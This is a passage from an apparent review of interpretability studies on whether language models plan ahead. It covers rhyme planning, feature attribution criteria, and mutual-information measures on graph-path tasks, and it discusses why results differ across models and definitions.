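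Their criteria can be too loose, though. In the same task, they trace the instruction-tuned model's plan for the "2" in $(n+2)$ back to the word "find" in the prompt. In their prompt format, "find" comes right after "Write a function to", before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers, so the model could not have been planning this formula there. Subtracting the feature changed the program, but it must have done so in some way other than removing a plan for the formula. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, and this feature is in the first layer.

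This shows that a feature can pass both criteria without representing a plan, though it doesn't cast doubt on the later features in the same example. Repeating the intervention with random features, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would show how often this happens.

### How far ahead the prompt is informative

None of these studies gives a general measure of how far ahead models prepare. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to provide one for small GPT-style models that they trained themselves. They compressed the hidden states of the whole prompt into a single code $A$ from a limited set, and the final hidden state for each later token into another code $B$. They then calculated the mutual information between the two,

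$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)p(b)},$$

which is zero if knowing one code tells us nothing about the other.

For text from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It stayed much higher when the model had to find a path through a graph whose connections were listed in the prompt. On short paths, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, which could mean that the model works backwards from the goal.

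Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. On short paths, the prompt's code shared six to eight times as much information with the correct path the model didn't write as it did with the decoy. On longer paths, it shared only 1.5 to 1.8 times as much.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They are right to be cautious, because the list of connections determines which paths are correct, so even a summary of the prompt that contained no solution could share information with later nodes. The method avoids the problem of a decoder that looks up facts itself, but it is still observational. To show that the model had chosen a later node in advance, the researchers would have to change that node's representation and check whether the earlier nodes changed too.

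### Why the studies disagree

Evidence of planning varies by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B received the same first line about a carrot, and only Haiku showed signs of planning. Within the Gemma 3 family, replacing the line break had no effect at 12 billion parameters and a large effect at 27 billion. Size can't fully explain the difference, since the same replacement had almost no effect in the much larger Llama 3 70B.

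Whether a model plans also depends on the task. Qwen3 14B plans for "accountant" when it chooses between "a" and "an", but it seldom plans a line of verse around its rhyme. Gemma 2 2B improvised its couplet but met the same researchers' criteria for planning in several programming tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn separate planning mechanisms for different tasks, starting with those that reduce training error most.

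They also point out that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. Even if a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it, and the model can go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so failing to prepare for a later word can make the rest of the sentence worse. Newer models with much more of this training may plan further ahead, but none of these studies tests that directly.

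The remaining disagreement is largely about how to define planning. Maar and colleagues find planning in every model because they count a rhyme sound as a goal and any increase in its likelihood as preparation. Ma and Rui find an active site at the line break in only one model because they look for where the information is used. A model without such a site could still plan from the last word of the first line. Researchers could measure how many words before the rhyme the preparation begins by running both Maar and colleagues' test and Hanna and Ameisen's test on the same Qwen3 couplets, cutting the second line off one word earlier each time.
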